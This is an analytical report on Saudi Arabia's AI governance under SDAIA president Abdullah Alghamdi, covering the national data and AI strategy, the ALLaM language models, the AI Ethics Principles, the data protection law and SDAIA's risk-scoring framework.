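# Abdullah Alghamdi on Saudi Arabia's AI strategy and ethics principles

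## Alghamdi, SDAIA and the national AI strategy

Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi is a Saudi software engineer who has been president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) since 2019. SDAIA is the state body that develops, oversees and regulates data and AI in Saudi Arabia. It wrote the country's national AI strategy and its seven AI Ethics Principles, enforces the privacy law, and runs a large part of the government's own computing. Alghamdi's statements about AI are therefore usually the closest thing to an official Saudi position, short of a royal order or cabinet decision. He speaks as an office-holder, and most of his statements reach the public through the state news agency, so they are better evidence of policy than of his private opinions. Two other officials are easy to confuse with him: Abdullah Alswaha, the communications minister, and Ahmed Al-Ghamdi, who runs SDAIA's training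 arm.

Alghamdi earned a bachelor's degree at King Saud University in Riyadh in 1991, then a master's and, in 1997, a doctorate in software engineering at the University of Sheffield. He was a consultant to the British arms company BAE Systems on military command and intelligence systems. Arab News' *Abdullah bin Sharaf Al-Ghamdi* (2019) has this work ending in 2010, while Saudipedia's encyclopedia entry *Abdullah Sharaf al-Ghamdi* (2025) dates it to 2011. At King Saud University he founded the country's first software engineering department and, in 2010, a centre for command-and-control systems that later became the AI centre Thakaa. He became a full professor in 2011. King Salman made him director of the National Information Center, the government's main data operator, in August 2019 and head of SDAIA that October, a post with the rank of minister. According to Saudipedia, he had also led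 the team that drafted the proposal for SDAIA.

### How SDAIA is built

King Salman created SDAIA on 30 August 2019 by Royal Order A/471, which appears in English in Amlak's *Royal Decrees* (2019). Under the order, the authority reports directly to the prime minister, and the deputy prime minister chairs its board. The king was also prime minister in 2019 and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was his deputy, so the crown prince became SDAIA's chairman. He has since become prime minister and kept the chair; the Saudi daily Okaz gives him both titles in 2026. The chain of command above Alghamdi is now very short, because the chairman of his board is also the prime minister. Alghamdi also does not pick his own senior colleagues. Arab News reported that royal decrees named a new vice-president of SDAIA and a new head of its data management office in May 2024.

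The original board had eight members besides the chairman. Four were the ministers of commerce and investment, finance, communications, and economy. The other four were security officials: the interior minister, the national security adviser, and the heads of general intelligence and state security. That is a large share for a body whose public statements are mostly about growth and services, but it fits the history of what SDAIA took over.

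SDAIA oversees three organisations. The National Information Center (NIC), which had belonged to the interior ministry since 1979, stores government data and operates the government's cloud services. The National Data Management Office (NDMO) writes data policies and checks that public bodies follow them. The National Center for AI (NCAI) does research, builds AI systems and helps carry out the strategy. Through these bodies SDAIA operates systems that many residents use, including the Nafath login for public services and Tawakkalna, an app it launched during the Covid-19 pandemic. Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025) also lists a National Data Bank, which brings together more than 150 government data sets, and a government cloud called Deem, which serves forty public bodies.

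SDAIA defines its remit broadly. Its framework of professional standards, *الإطار الوطني للمعايير المهنية للبيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي*, describes it as the national reference for regulating and developing data and AI, with primary authority over operation, research and innovation. *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), a paper by the consultancy DGA Group, also includes AI development in SDAIA's mandate and ranks it as the kingdom's most important regulator for data and AI. According to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the law firm CMS, SDAIA leads strategy and issues guidance on AI but enforces mainly through the Personal Data Protection Law. An obvious objection is that one agency both promotes and polices AI. Alghamdi has held posts on both sides, since an undated biography, Constellation Research's *HE Prof Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi*, also records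 his appointment as chairman of the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence.

### The National Strategy for Data and AI

Alghamdi launched the National Strategy for Data and AI (NSDAI) on 21 October 2020, at the first Global AI Summit in Riyadh. Al Amir reported in *Saudi Arabia launches national AI strategy* that Alghamdi spoke on the crown prince's behalf. The strategy is part of Vision 2030, the state programme to make the economy less dependent on oil. The published text, SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020), is mainly a plan for economic development.

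The plan has three stages. Until 2025 the state would use data and AI for the priorities it had already set under Vision 2030. By 2030 it would have the foundations of an advantage in a few niches. Saudi Arabia would compete as an exporter of AI products only after that. SDAIA sorted the work into six dimensions (ambition, skills, policies and regulations, investment, research and innovation, and ecosystem) and fifteen streams of initiatives. It chose education, government, healthcare, energy and mobility as the first five sectors.

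The regulatory dimension matters most for what SDAIA did later. Its objective is to enact "the most welcoming legislation for Data & AI businesses and talents", and elsewhere SDAIA promises "minimum red-tape". The same passage commits the state to a framework for ethical AI and to standards for privacy, on the grounds that stable rules benefit investors as well as society. So two years before it published any draft principles, SDAIA was already treating ethics rules partly as a way to attract business. It also promised that after 2025 government data would be open by default unless security, data protection or privacy prevented it.

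By 2030, SDAIA wanted the workforce to include about 15,000 data and AI specialists and 5,000 experts, and about 40% of all workers to have basic data and AI skills. It also wanted around 300 start-ups and SAR 75 billion ($20 billion) of investment, including SAR 30 billion from abroad. It aimed to rank among the top ten countries in open data and the top twenty in scientific publications. This list does not include the best-known target, a place among the top fifteen countries in AI, which Alghamdi announced in his launch speech, as Wamda (2020) reported. That target has since become part of the standard account of the strategy, and Oxford Business Group's *Smart moves* still listed it among the central targets in 2025.

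Most of the recent progress figures come from the Saudi state. Indiplomacy's *Saudi Arabia advances artificial intelligence development through national strategy* relays a 2026 Saudi Press Agency report with figures for ranking, funding and training. The agency credits the ranking to the Global AI Index, which the British news company Tortoise Media started in 2019, but does not say who measured funding or training. The available figure for start-ups is weaker still, because it comes from *SDAIA (Saudi Data and AI Authority)*, a page on the unofficial website Saudi Vision 2030 that also does not say who measured it.

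| Target for 2030 | Latest figure | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 15 countries in AI | 14th in 2025 | Global AI Index, via the Saudi Press Agency in Indiplomacy |
| $20 billion of investment in data and AI | About $9.1 billion in funding for AI companies | Saudi Press Agency, in Indiplomacy |
| 20,000 specialists and experts | More than 11,000 specialists trained | Saudi Press Agency, in Indiplomacy |
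| 300 start-ups | 664 AI companies | Unofficial site Saudi Vision 2030 |

Only the ranking measures the same thing as its target, which Saudi Arabia reached five years early on this one index. Funding for AI companies is only part of investment in data and AI, so the $9.1 billion figure may understate progress towards the $20 billion target. The training figure probably overstates progress, because the target counts people in the workforce and not everyone who finishes a course goes to work in the field. The count of 664 AI companies may include old and foreign firms, so it does not show that Saudi Arabia has doubled its target of 300 start-ups.

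Alghamdi's stated aims for the strategy have changed little. In October 2020 he said it would make Saudi Arabia "the place where data and AI innovations will become reality" and would serve the country's "national transformation priorities", according to The National's *Saudi Arabia unveils national strategy for data and AI*. In a speech in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, reported in Arab News' *SDAIA president says Saudi Arabia is building an integrated AI ecosystem* (2026), he gave the goals as better government services, competitiveness, human capacity and quality of life. He described AI as a trusted national capability that rests on three pillars: people, a national AI ecosystem with its own digital infrastructure, and governance, by which he meant responsible and measurable AI under a national framework in line with international standards. Governance is more prominent in the 2026 speech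 than in his quoted words from 2020, but it still serves a development goal.

### ALLaM and sovereign AI

The idea of a trusted national capability is close to sovereign AI, a state's aim to control its own models, data and computing instead of renting them from foreign companies. The main Saudi example is ALLaM, a family of Arabic and English language models that SDAIA's researchers at the NCAI built and described in July 2024. In *ALLaM*, Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) gave a cultural reason for the project: the leading models learn mostly from English text and often lack a connection to regional norms, which could slowly erode regional identities.

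The team built three of the four models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, from the published weights of Llama-2, a model from the American company Meta. Llama-2 handled Arabic badly. A language model reads text as tokens, chunks of characters from a fixed list, and Llama-2's list had so few Arabic entries that the model often had to split words into single letters or even bytes. Arabic text therefore took up more tokens, which made training and use slower and left less room for long documents. The team built a second token list from Arabic text and added the entries that Meta's list lacked.

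Each new token then needed a vector, the row of numbers that represents it in the model. The researchers split each new token into pieces from the old list, averaged the vectors of those pieces and used the average as a starting point. In their tests, the model learned Arabic far faster from these averages than from random numbers.

The team then continued the training on a mixture of 55% English and 45% Arabic, a ratio it chose after trying six. The two smaller Llama-based models were trained on 1.2 trillion tokens of this mixture and the largest on 600 billion. The team collected 270 billion tokens of original Arabic from websites, news, books and transcripts, and produced another 270 billion by machine-translating English text, partly because Arabic text was scarce. The translated text also made training more stable and helped the models keep their English. The fourth model, with 7 billion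 parameters, used Llama-2's architecture but was trained from scratch, first on 4 trillion tokens of English and then on the mixture. The whole effort took about 5 million hours of processor time on A100 chips, which the American company Nvidia designs.

After training the models on millions of sample instructions and replies, the team finished with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give a preferred answer than a rejected one. It collected 25,854 pairs of preferred and rejected answers on subjects including Middle Eastern culture, religion, human rights and illegal activities, and people checked every preferred answer. A state laboratory thus decided what counts as a good reply on religion or human rights, and if sovereignty over a model means control of its values, the laboratory exercised it largely at this stage.

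ALLaM's reported results were good for 2024. On an Arabic test of general knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 75.9%, against 40.8% for the Llama-2 chat model of the same size and 62.4% for Jais, a rival Arabic model with 30 billion parameters. Bari and colleagues counted it as best on five of eight Arabic tests, including a tie with Meta's newer Llama 3. In English it mostly came second to Llama 3. Not every comparison is reliable. The large Llama 3 scored only 36.3% on the same Arabic knowledge test, while its 8-billion version scored 54%, which looks more like a fault in the testing than a lack of knowledge. Human judges placed the 13-billion ALLaM behind GPT-4 and about level with Command R+, a much larger model.

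ALLaM's developers warned of bias, convincing falsehoods, leaks of personal data and over-reliance, and told anyone who deploys the model to run their own safety tests first. *Large Language Models and Arabic Content* (2025), a review of the field, adds that ALLaM still has trouble with the range of Arabic dialects.

The data were the most Saudi part of ALLaM. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more than 400 experts and 160 government organisations helped to compile them. The paper also credits ALLaM with over 3 trillion training tokens, but the developers' count includes the 2 trillion on which Meta had already trained Llama-2. SDAIA controlled the Arabic data, the adaptation and the finished weights, which gave it real control over how the system behaves, but it depended on American suppliers for the base model and the chips.

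In May 2025 the crown prince launched Humain, an AI company owned by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the state's sovereign wealth fund, and ALLaM moved from SDAIA to Humain. That August Humain released Humain Chat, an Arabic chat application built on a 34-billion-parameter version of the model. According to the unofficial site Saudi Vision 2030, SDAIA now supplies mandate and governance, the PIF supplies capital, and Humain combines infrastructure and models. Moving the flagship model out of SDAIA partly answers the objection that the regulator both promotes and polices AI. However, the crown prince chairs SDAIA, the PIF and Humain, so the three are not separate at the top.

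In 2026, ALLaM is a state company's product. Its published scores do not show how good it is now, because they compare it with models from 2024 that are several generations old. State attention has also moved towards computing capacity, where Alswaha, rather than Alghamdi, is the main voice. The communications ministry, MCIT, quotes Alswaha, its minister, as saying in 2026 that data centre capacity had grown from under 80 to more than 440 megawatts. In September he was in Silicon Valley to court AI companies, and Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) reported a plan for over 14 gigawatts, about thirty times as much. The Saudi Press Agency credits a single government site, the Hexagon Data Center, with 480 megawatts, which is more than the minister's national total, so one of the two numbers presumably describes planned capacity.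 Hosting foreign AI companies is a different aim from building a national model, and it gives the state much more control over where the machines are than over what runs on them.

### The Year of AI and the training programme

The cabinet named 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence. In a statement printed by Okaz, Alghamdi thanked the king and the crown prince and presented the decision as a way to rally the country and show its standing abroad. He said AI had become one of the main engines of the world economy and that the kingdom wanted to use it "to serve humanity as a whole". He called on public bodies, companies and citizens to take part, but mentioned no new law or budget to accompany the designation. He discussed AI again on 1 October 2026, after the crown prince had delivered the annual royal speech to the Shura Council, the kingdom's appointed advisory assembly. In the daily Al-Madina,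 he listed its uses as higher productivity, better services, support for decision-making, new investment opportunities and the training of Saudis.

In 2025 SDAIA started SAMAI (One Million Saudis in AI) to teach people to use AI in daily life and at work. Ahmed Al-Ghamdi, the head of the training arm, told Joudah (2026), in *Saudi Arabia trains over 1m people in push for ethical AI*, that an important part of the course dealt with ethics, responsible use and data protection. On 14 September 2026 Abdullah Alghamdi said that more than 1.2 million participants had graduated, a figure given in both Al-Eqtisadiah's *منتدى أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي يبحث حوكمة القطاع من الرياض* (2026) and Akhbaar24's *40 برنامجًا أكاديميًا للذكاء الاصطناعي منذ بداية العام*.

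This is SDAIA's count of its own graduates, and it measures attendance more than skill. It is relevant to the strategy's aim of basic AI literacy for 40% of the workforce, but nobody can calculate from it what share of the workforce has been trained, because SAMAI set out to train Saudis, whether or not they have jobs, and the workforce includes millions of foreigners. A short general course does even less to meet the strategy's target of 20,000 specialists. To address this, Alghamdi plans a second programme, SAMAI 2, which will go sector by sector through energy, health, industry, education and agriculture and is meant to produce specialists in each.

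## The AI Ethics Principles, from the 2022 draft to the 2023 text

The AI Ethics Principles are seven principles for anyone in Saudi Arabia who develops or adopts AI, with a procedure for applying them while a system is being built and used. SDAIA published a draft in August 2022 and the final Arabic text, *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, in September 2023. The final text cites cabinet decision 292, which tasked SDAIA with writing policies, standards and controls for data and AI, sending them to public and private bodies, and following up on compliance. Neither the king nor the cabinet issued the principles themselves.

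### The draft and Alghamdi's statement

SDAIA announced the consultation on 17 August 2022 and gave the public until 1 September to comment, according to DataGuidance's *Saudi Arabia* (2022). On 14 September it presented the draft at the second Global AI Summit in Riyadh, and Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia announces AI Ethics Principles for public consultation* (2022) reported this as the start of a consultation. Either SDAIA had extended the deadline or comments had already closed.

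In a short statement for the occasion, Alghamdi said the principles would help "move into the next generation of innovation" in many projects, and that SDAIA had done "an excellent job" of setting out its responsibilities in using AI. He hoped SDAIA would go on to build AI that exceeded these expectations. He did not name any risk the principles were meant to reduce or say what would happen to anyone who ignored them. Majid Altuwaijri, who ran the National Center for AI, addressed ethics more directly, telling the summit that the principles would help his centre use AI in a "measured, data-responsible and ethical way". Alghamdi's words sound like a prepared press quote, so they are weak evidence of what he thinks about AI ethics. They are consistent with the 2020 strategy, in which SDAIA had already treated ethics rules partly as a way to help business.

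The final text is numbered both 1.0 and 2.0, so "Version 1.0" can mean either that text or the 2022 draft, depending on who is writing. SDAIA, which numbers only the final text, printed "first edition, September 2023" on the Arabic text. Meenagh, Koroleva and Tucker (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law*, a guide by lawyers at Latham & Watkins, cite the English text as Version 1.0, and Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) also calls it the first version. Baker McKenzie's briefing, *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*, and a lawyers' note published by GCCBDI, a Gulf institute for company directors, use 2.0 because they also count the draft, which the GCCBDI note labels 1.0. An SDAIA official, Alrebdi bin Fahd Alrebdi, head of the National Data Management Office, also dated the document from the draft when he said at the 2024 summit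 that SDAIA had presented it in 2022, as Alkhafji News (2024) reported.

### What the principles ask of a builder

SDAIA's Arabic text gives each principle a general statement and then a list of controls. In short, they ask for the following:

- Fairness: developers must prevent or reduce bias, discrimination and stereotyping, whether the cause lies in the data or the algorithm. They choose measures of fairness at the start and keep checking whether results differ between groups.
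- Privacy and security: developers use the least personal data the system needs, follow the PDPL (the privacy law), and protect the data, the model and its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from attack. They may build a system that profiles people only if the organisation's chief data officer approves or a sector regulator's code of conduct allows it.
- Humanity: designers work from human rights and the kingdom's cultural values. Their system must not deceive or manipulate people, and should leave them free to choose.
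- Social and environmental benefits: the system should do some good for society or the environment, and whoever runs it must keep assessing its social, cultural, economic and environmental effects.
- Reliability and safety: the system must do what its designers specified, cope with unexpected events and not endanger anyone. SDAIA's example of a danger is a self-driving car that fails to recognise a living being. People must oversee any decision that is irreversible or concerns the preservation of life.
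- Transparency and explainability: people affected by a decision should be able to find out how the system reached it, and to complain. Developers document their data and keep decisions traceable.
- Accountability and responsibility: designers, developers, operators and assessors carry the ethical responsibility for decisions that may cause harm. They should be named, and people should be able to contact them.

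Only some of this is easy to test. A builder can measure error rates or compare results for men and women, but there is no obvious test for whether a system promotes human prosperity. The humanity principle poses a harder problem because SDAIA asks designers to respect both human rights and Saudi social and cultural values at almost every stage, but gives no rule for cases where the two conflict.

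One of the strongest restrictions appears in the controls for reliability and safety, where SDAIA writes that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. This is notable because SDAIA's original board had four security officials. However, SDAIA does not list mass surveillance among its examples of unacceptable risk, and the Arabic wording is "should not" rather than "must not".

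### The four risk levels

SDAIA sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and the amount of work depends on the level. *Saudi Arabia* (Lexis, 2023), which reported SDAIA's approval of the final version, noted that the levels were new.

| Risk level | SDAIA's examples | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little or none | Spam filters | No restrictions, though SDAIA recommends following the principles |
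| Limited | Technical programs for "function, development and performance" | The principles apply |
| High, meaning a high risk to basic human rights | None | Conformity assessments before and after, plus the principles and any relevant law |
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, exploitation of children, distortion of behaviour that may cause physical or psychological harm | SDAIA does not allow the system |

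The high level is the least developed of the four, although it should matter most in practice. Meenagh and colleagues point out that SDAIA gives no examples of high-risk systems and no details of the conformity assessments. SDAIA also does not name a body to carry out the assessments or a standard to pass. It provides no method for deciding which level a system belongs to, so the organisation that wants to use the system makes the first judgement. SDAIA introduced a repeatable process for assessing risk only in its Risk framework of 2026, which the law firm Gowling WLG describes as a governance tool rather than a technical standard.

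### Controls, roles and SDAIA's part

SDAIA divides the life of an AI system into four stages. In planning and design, the team defines the problem, chooses a technique, and studies the risks and the alternatives. It then prepares the data by collecting, checking and cleaning it. Next it builds the model, tests it and assesses the risks again. Finally it deploys the system, monitors it and reviews it regularly to decide whether the design has to change. The controls for each principle follow these stages, so a team considers fairness, for example, at all four.

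Two annexes cover how to put the principles into practice. One describes ten tools, including a public fairness report in non-technical language, an ethical impact assessment and an algorithm audit. The other is a checklist of 75 questions, 28 of them on planning and design. The questions include whether users of a chatbot know they are talking to a machine, whether anyone harmed can get compensation, and whether the team has a way to assess if its system encourages people to become attached to it. A column beside the questions shows which also apply to third parties, such as an outside supplier.

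An adopting entity, an organisation that applies the principles to its own systems, must fill four roles. The head of the organisation or its chief data officer approves the ethics plan and the annual ethics report, and deals with SDAIA. A compliance officer develops the strategy and oversees the work. An AI officer runs the work day to day, sets the targets and trains staff. An AI system assessor audits the systems, including those bought from outside. SDAIA defines the assessor as any person or company that audits AI systems. It does not require the assessor to be independent, so an organisation can give the job to an employee.

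SDAIA keeps the principles up to date, writes guides, gives advice and monitors compliance. It does this monitoring mainly through a voluntary register. SDAIA may measure how well registered organisations comply, using their progress on the checklist, the results of internal or external assessments, and their own targets. It may then award them badges for their products or services.

### An example: screening job applicants

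If a Saudi company wanted software to read job applications and pick a shortlist, the software's risk level would be uncertain. The Arabic word for "function" in SDAIA's limited-risk example, *wazifa*, also means "job", so a reader of the Arabic could take the example to cover employment software. The English word "function" suggests ordinary technical programs. The more cautious choice is the high level, because a biased shortlist can shut people out of work over their sex or religion, which is a matter of basic rights. The company would then need conformity assessments, and would have to work out for itself what they involve. Scoring applicants on their general social behaviour would come close to the social scoring that SDAIA prohibits.

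In the planning stage, the company decides which groups the software could harm, how to measure fairness, and which results count as fair. Say it decides that women must reach the shortlist at no less than 80% of the rate for men. It also does the impact assessment the PDPL requires and, because the software profiles people, gets the chief data officer's approval.

The company then prepares its past hiring records as training data. It has to check that they do not systematically leave out some groups, and remove the sensitive attributes it identified earlier, here the applicant's sex. Removing this attribute offers limited protection, since a model can often infer it from other details, such as the name of a school or a gap in employment. SDAIA partly allows for this by telling engineers that their choice of features can harm vulnerable groups. The company still needs each applicant's sex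 to run the fairness test, so it has to store that information outside the model.

In a trial, the software shortlists 120 of 600 men (20%) and 48 of 400 women (12%). Women reach the shortlist at 60% of the rate for men, so the model fails the company's own test. The fairness controls require the company to record the reasons. Under a separate control, the responsible staff approve a model after successful tests, so the company should fix this one before using it, but SDAIA never states outright that a failed fairness test blocks a launch. SDAIA also sets no threshold of its own, so a company that had chosen 50% at the start would have passed with the same shortlist.

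After launch, the company monitors the same rates and investigates if they cross the threshold. Applicants should be able to learn how the software reached its result, and to complain. A recruiter with the authority to overrule the software would meet the general requirement for human oversight. The compliance officer and AI officer supervise this process, and the assessor audits it. If the company bought the software, it should have checked the supplier's documents and ethics work before paying. SDAIA has no set role in this process and may never learn that the software exists unless the company registers.

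### The waiver that disappeared

The 2022 draft made an exception for some systems with an important public purpose, which the final text does not. According to the note published by GCCBDI, a developer could build a system that broke the principles if it showed good cause, meaning that the system's purpose was to maintain public health, protect lives or protect the kingdom's vital interests. DataGuidance describes the exception slightly differently, as an exclusion of AI for public health and safety from the draft's scope. That would mean the principles never applied to such systems, so developers would not have had to give reasons for setting them aside.

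According to the GCCBDI note, the removal suggests that SDAIA now wants ethics to underpin all AI projects "without exception". The note is right about the general waiver. The final text covers public bodies and has no exemption for security services or the kingdom's vital interests, which makes the line about mass surveillance stronger than it would have been under the draft.

"Without exception" overstates the text as a whole, though. Systems with little or no risk face no restrictions. A developer may feed sensitive data into a model if the system's accuracy or purpose requires it, provided the developer gives reasons and identifies a substitute. A manager can approve profiling. SDAIA accepts that making a system explainable can reduce its performance somewhat, and advises builders to weigh the drawbacks against the benefits. SDAIA removed one broad exception for important public purposes,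 but smaller ones remain, and the organisation building the system mostly decides when they apply.

### Whether the principles bind anyone

The principles are not legally binding, though much of the text reads as if they were. SDAIA defines an adopting entity as any public or private body or individual that has to comply with them. The text uses "must" throughout, including for appointing staff to the four roles, and does not allow systems with unacceptable risk. The law firm Morrison Foerster therefore describes SDAIA as the regulatory, supervisory and enforcement authority and the four roles as a requirement. Yet registration is optional, as are the reports that registered organisations submit. In its note, the GCCBDI found the scope obligatory in some places and optional in others, and asked for clarification.

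SDAIA attached no penalty to the principles, which decides the question. Meenagh and colleagues state that the principles are not legally binding and that they know of no specific power to enforce them. CMS reaches the same conclusion about SDAIA's AI guidance in general, but adds that it can bind where it is linked to an enforceable law. The company in the example may therefore break the PDPL, and face a penalty under that law, if it skips the impact assessment for personal data. It would face no penalty for never appointing an AI officer, because that breaks only the principles. The cabinet decision behind the principles does not change this, because a mandate to write standards and follow up on them does not by itself create an offence.

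Differences between the Arabic and English versions add to the confusion, and the English seems stricter. The English text, as Meenagh and colleagues quote it, makes people involved with a system "ethically responsible and liable" for its effects, while the Arabic mentions only ethical responsibility. They also report that SDAIA may investigate and audit compliance with the help of other regulators. In the Arabic text, SDAIA's tasks include measuring compliance through the voluntary register and coordinating with the government bodies that supervise each sector. The Arabic principles apply to those who develop or adopt AI, while the English ones also apply to people affected by it, so a rejected job applicant would fall under the same principles as the employer.

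The law firm White & Case writes in an undated guide on JD Supra that the principles "remain in draft" and therefore have no legal force. The guide mentions documents from January 2024, so it postdates SDAIA's approval of the final version. The firm is right that compliance is voluntary but wrong about the reason, because the final text is not binding either. Binding force would have to come from another instrument. SDAIA's 2026 draft Responsible AI Policy is a step in that direction, with registration requirements for some systems. According to the policy consultancy Access Partnership, the draft also has a different set of four risk levels: critical, high, limited and low.

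## The data law, guidelines and risk rules behind the principles

SDAIA attached no penalty to its seven principles, so legal pressure on Saudi organisations that use AI comes from other rules, at present mainly the Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL), which covers personal data whether or not AI is involved. SDAIA has also drafted a policy with duties specific to AI, and issued a method for scoring AI risks and two sets of guidelines. The table lists these from binding to advisory.

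| Instrument | Status | What SDAIA can enforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PDPL and its regulations | In force, with compliance generally due since September 2024 | Warnings and fines for misuse of personal data |
| Responsible AI Policy | Draft, consultation closed in May 2026 | Nothing yet |
| Risk framework | Launched in July 2026 | Nothing by itself |
| Deepfake and generative AI guidelines | Issued | Nothing by themselves |

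### The Personal Data Protection Law

King Salman issued the PDPL by royal decree on 16 September 2021. It was due to take effect on 23 March 2022, but the government in effect suspended it, consulted the public late that year and amended it (O'Connell, *An overview of Saudi Arabia's amended Personal Data Protection Law*). A second royal decree approved the amendments on 27 March 2023. The amended law took effect on 14 September 2023, and most organisations had a year to comply (DLA Piper, *Data Protection in Saudi Arabia*). SDAIA issued several more regulations in August and September 2024 (Chambers, *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, 2026), so some of the detail came only weeks before the deadline.

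The law can apply to AI training data and to the prompts that staff type into a chatbot, because it defines personal data broadly. *Personal Data Protection Law* (2024), an English text of the amended law, includes any data that could identify a person directly or indirectly, "regardless of its source or form", and gives photos and videos as examples.

Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on its patients' scans. The law requires consent for processing personal data and for changing the purpose, so a patient's consent to treatment does not cover training. Akin Gump (2023) discussed the exceptions to consent in an alert on the amendments. The most useful one for an AI developer is the organisation's legitimate interests. The hospital cannot rely on it because it excludes sensitive data, which include health, genetic and biometric data as well as data on religion and political belief. If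 the hospital rents computing power abroad, it must also follow a separate regulation on transfers, published together with *The Implementing Regulation of the Personal Data Protection Law* (2023). The simplest solution is to remove everything that could identify a patient, since the data then fall outside the definition of personal data, but this is hard to guarantee with medical records.

Committees at SDAIA review most violations. Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026) reports that they can issue warnings or fines of up to SAR 5 million (about $1.3 million), and double the fine for a repeat offence. A fine of that size would hurt a small Saudi firm but hardly affect a global AI company. Under the European Union's data law, fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

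In April 2025 SDAIA announced that the committees were considering complaints, as Riyadh Daily reported in *Specialized Committees Consider Personal Data Protection Law Violations in Saudi Arabia*. In a later statement, printed in Riyadh Daily's *Personal Data Protection Law Committees to Impose Penalties on Confirmed Violations*, SDAIA said the committees had issued 48 decisions confirming violations "last year". Okaz carried the same announcement in January 2026, so "last year" means 2025. The violations included disclosing data without legal justification, protecting data poorly and sending marketing messages without consent.

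SDAIA announced further decisions in July 2026 but gave no new total. Okaz reported fines and warnings, some of them for organisations that had failed to report a data leak within 72 hours or to appoint a data protection officer. SDAIA did not name the offenders or give the size of the fines in either announcement, and none of the violations it described was specific to AI. So there is good evidence that SDAIA enforces the law, but little evidence that the law has yet changed how anyone builds or uses AI.

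### The Responsible AI Policy and the missing AI statute

SDAIA consulted on its draft Responsible AI Policy from 3 April to 3 May 2026. The policy would cover government bodies, companies, non-profits and individuals who develop, use or publish AI applications in Saudi Arabia, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026). Organisations would have to protect data at every stage, set up a way to report incidents and stress-test their systems continuously. Developers would also have to embed watermarks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026). The most demanding duty would fall on government bodies, which would have to notify SDAIA immediately after a serious incident and shut the system down as far as necessary to limit further harm.

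The policy is not yet final or binding. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Responsible AI Policy* (2026) still listed it as "processing consultation" in August 2026, and SDAIA does not appear to have adopted it since. Adoption might change little unless SDAIA or the cabinet also decides what happens to organisations that ignore the policy.

Saudi Arabia has no AI statute, and CMS reports that the government has not announced a formal process to write one. Despite its name, the draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 is about data hosting. It would create "data embassies", which would let foreign entities host data in Saudi Arabia under their own countries' laws. The government has not enacted it. The Arab News headline *SDAIA chief calls for strong legal frameworks to mitigate AI risks* suggests that Alghamdi may want more law than this, though "legal frameworks" could describe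 the PDPL as well as a future AI law.

### The risk framework

The National AI Risk Management Framework is a method for finding, scoring and treating the risks of an AI system, meant for every public and private organisation in Saudi Arabia. Gowling WLG dates its publication to April 2026, but Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework* (2026) gives 14 July, the day Arab News reported the launch in *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026). The US International Trade Administration's undated notice, *National AI Risk Management Framework Released*, describes a draft still open for comment. SDAIA most likely consulted on a draft, completed the text in April and officially launched it on 14 July.

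The process has five phases, which an organisation repeats for as long as it uses the system:

1. Context and scope. The organisation describes the system's purpose, users, data and permitted uses, and decides where a person has to check its work.
2. Identification. It lists the risks under seven headings: bias and harm, privacy and security, misinformation, harmful use, human-machine interaction, socioeconomic and environmental effects, and safety and limitations. The last includes a system doing things nobody meant it to do.
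3. Assessment. It scores each risk for likelihood and impact.
4. Treatment. It avoids the risk, reduces it, transfers part of it through a contract or insurance, or accepts it. It then assesses what remains and decides whether to approve, restrict or stop the system.
5. Monitoring. It watches for errors and changes in performance, investigates incidents and updates its list of risks.

The launch announcement, in Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks*, counts four phases because it combines identification and assessment.

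For the score, likelihood runs from 1 to 4: rare (under 1% a year), unlikely (1–10%), likely (10–50%) and near-certain (50% or more). Impact also runs from 1 to 4: low, medium, high and catastrophic. SDAIA reserves the top impact rating for the worst harms, such as threats to public safety, loss of basic rights or large leaks of sensitive data. Multiplying the two numbers gives a score between 1 and 16. Scores of 1–2 are low, 3–6 medium, 8–12 high, and 16 catastrophic. A harm with catastrophic impact can therefore land in three different levels:

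| Chance of the catastrophe in a year | Calculation | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1% | 1 × 4 = 4 | Medium |
| 1–10% | 2 × 4 = 8 | High |
| 10–50% | 3 × 4 = 12 | High |
| 50% or more | 4 × 4 = 16 | Catastrophic |

This method underrates rare, extreme risks. A catastrophe with a yearly chance of under 1% scores 4, the same as a trivial fault that is almost certain to happen (4 × 1) and less than a medium harm that is likely (3 × 2 = 6). For example, a health database with a 0.9% chance each year of leaking a million patients' records would have an expected loss of 9,000 records a year, but it would score the same as a drafting tool that is sure to misspell a hundred names a year.

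The scale causes this, because a rise in likelihood from 0.9% to 50%, more than fiftyfold, only multiplies the score by four. The lowest band also has no lower limit, so a chance of one in 200 scores the same as one in a million.

Scoring each system separately also hides the systems' combined risk. If 100 agencies each ran a system with an independent 0.9% yearly chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 60%. Every agency could correctly report a medium risk even though the national risk would score 16 on SDAIA's own scale.

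SDAIA defines risk as a combination of likelihood, severity and uncertainty about how a model will behave in practice, but its risk formula has no separate term for uncertainty. This matters most for extreme harms, because an organisation with no past cases to go on can easily put them in the lowest band.

In the framework's defence, a risk's score does not determine how an organisation must treat it. The organisation can still avoid or reduce a medium risk, and must keep reviewing any risk it accepts. A simple grid also lets managers in different organisations compare risks. SDAIA could keep the grid and add a rule that senior managers must review every risk with a catastrophic impact, however unlikely.

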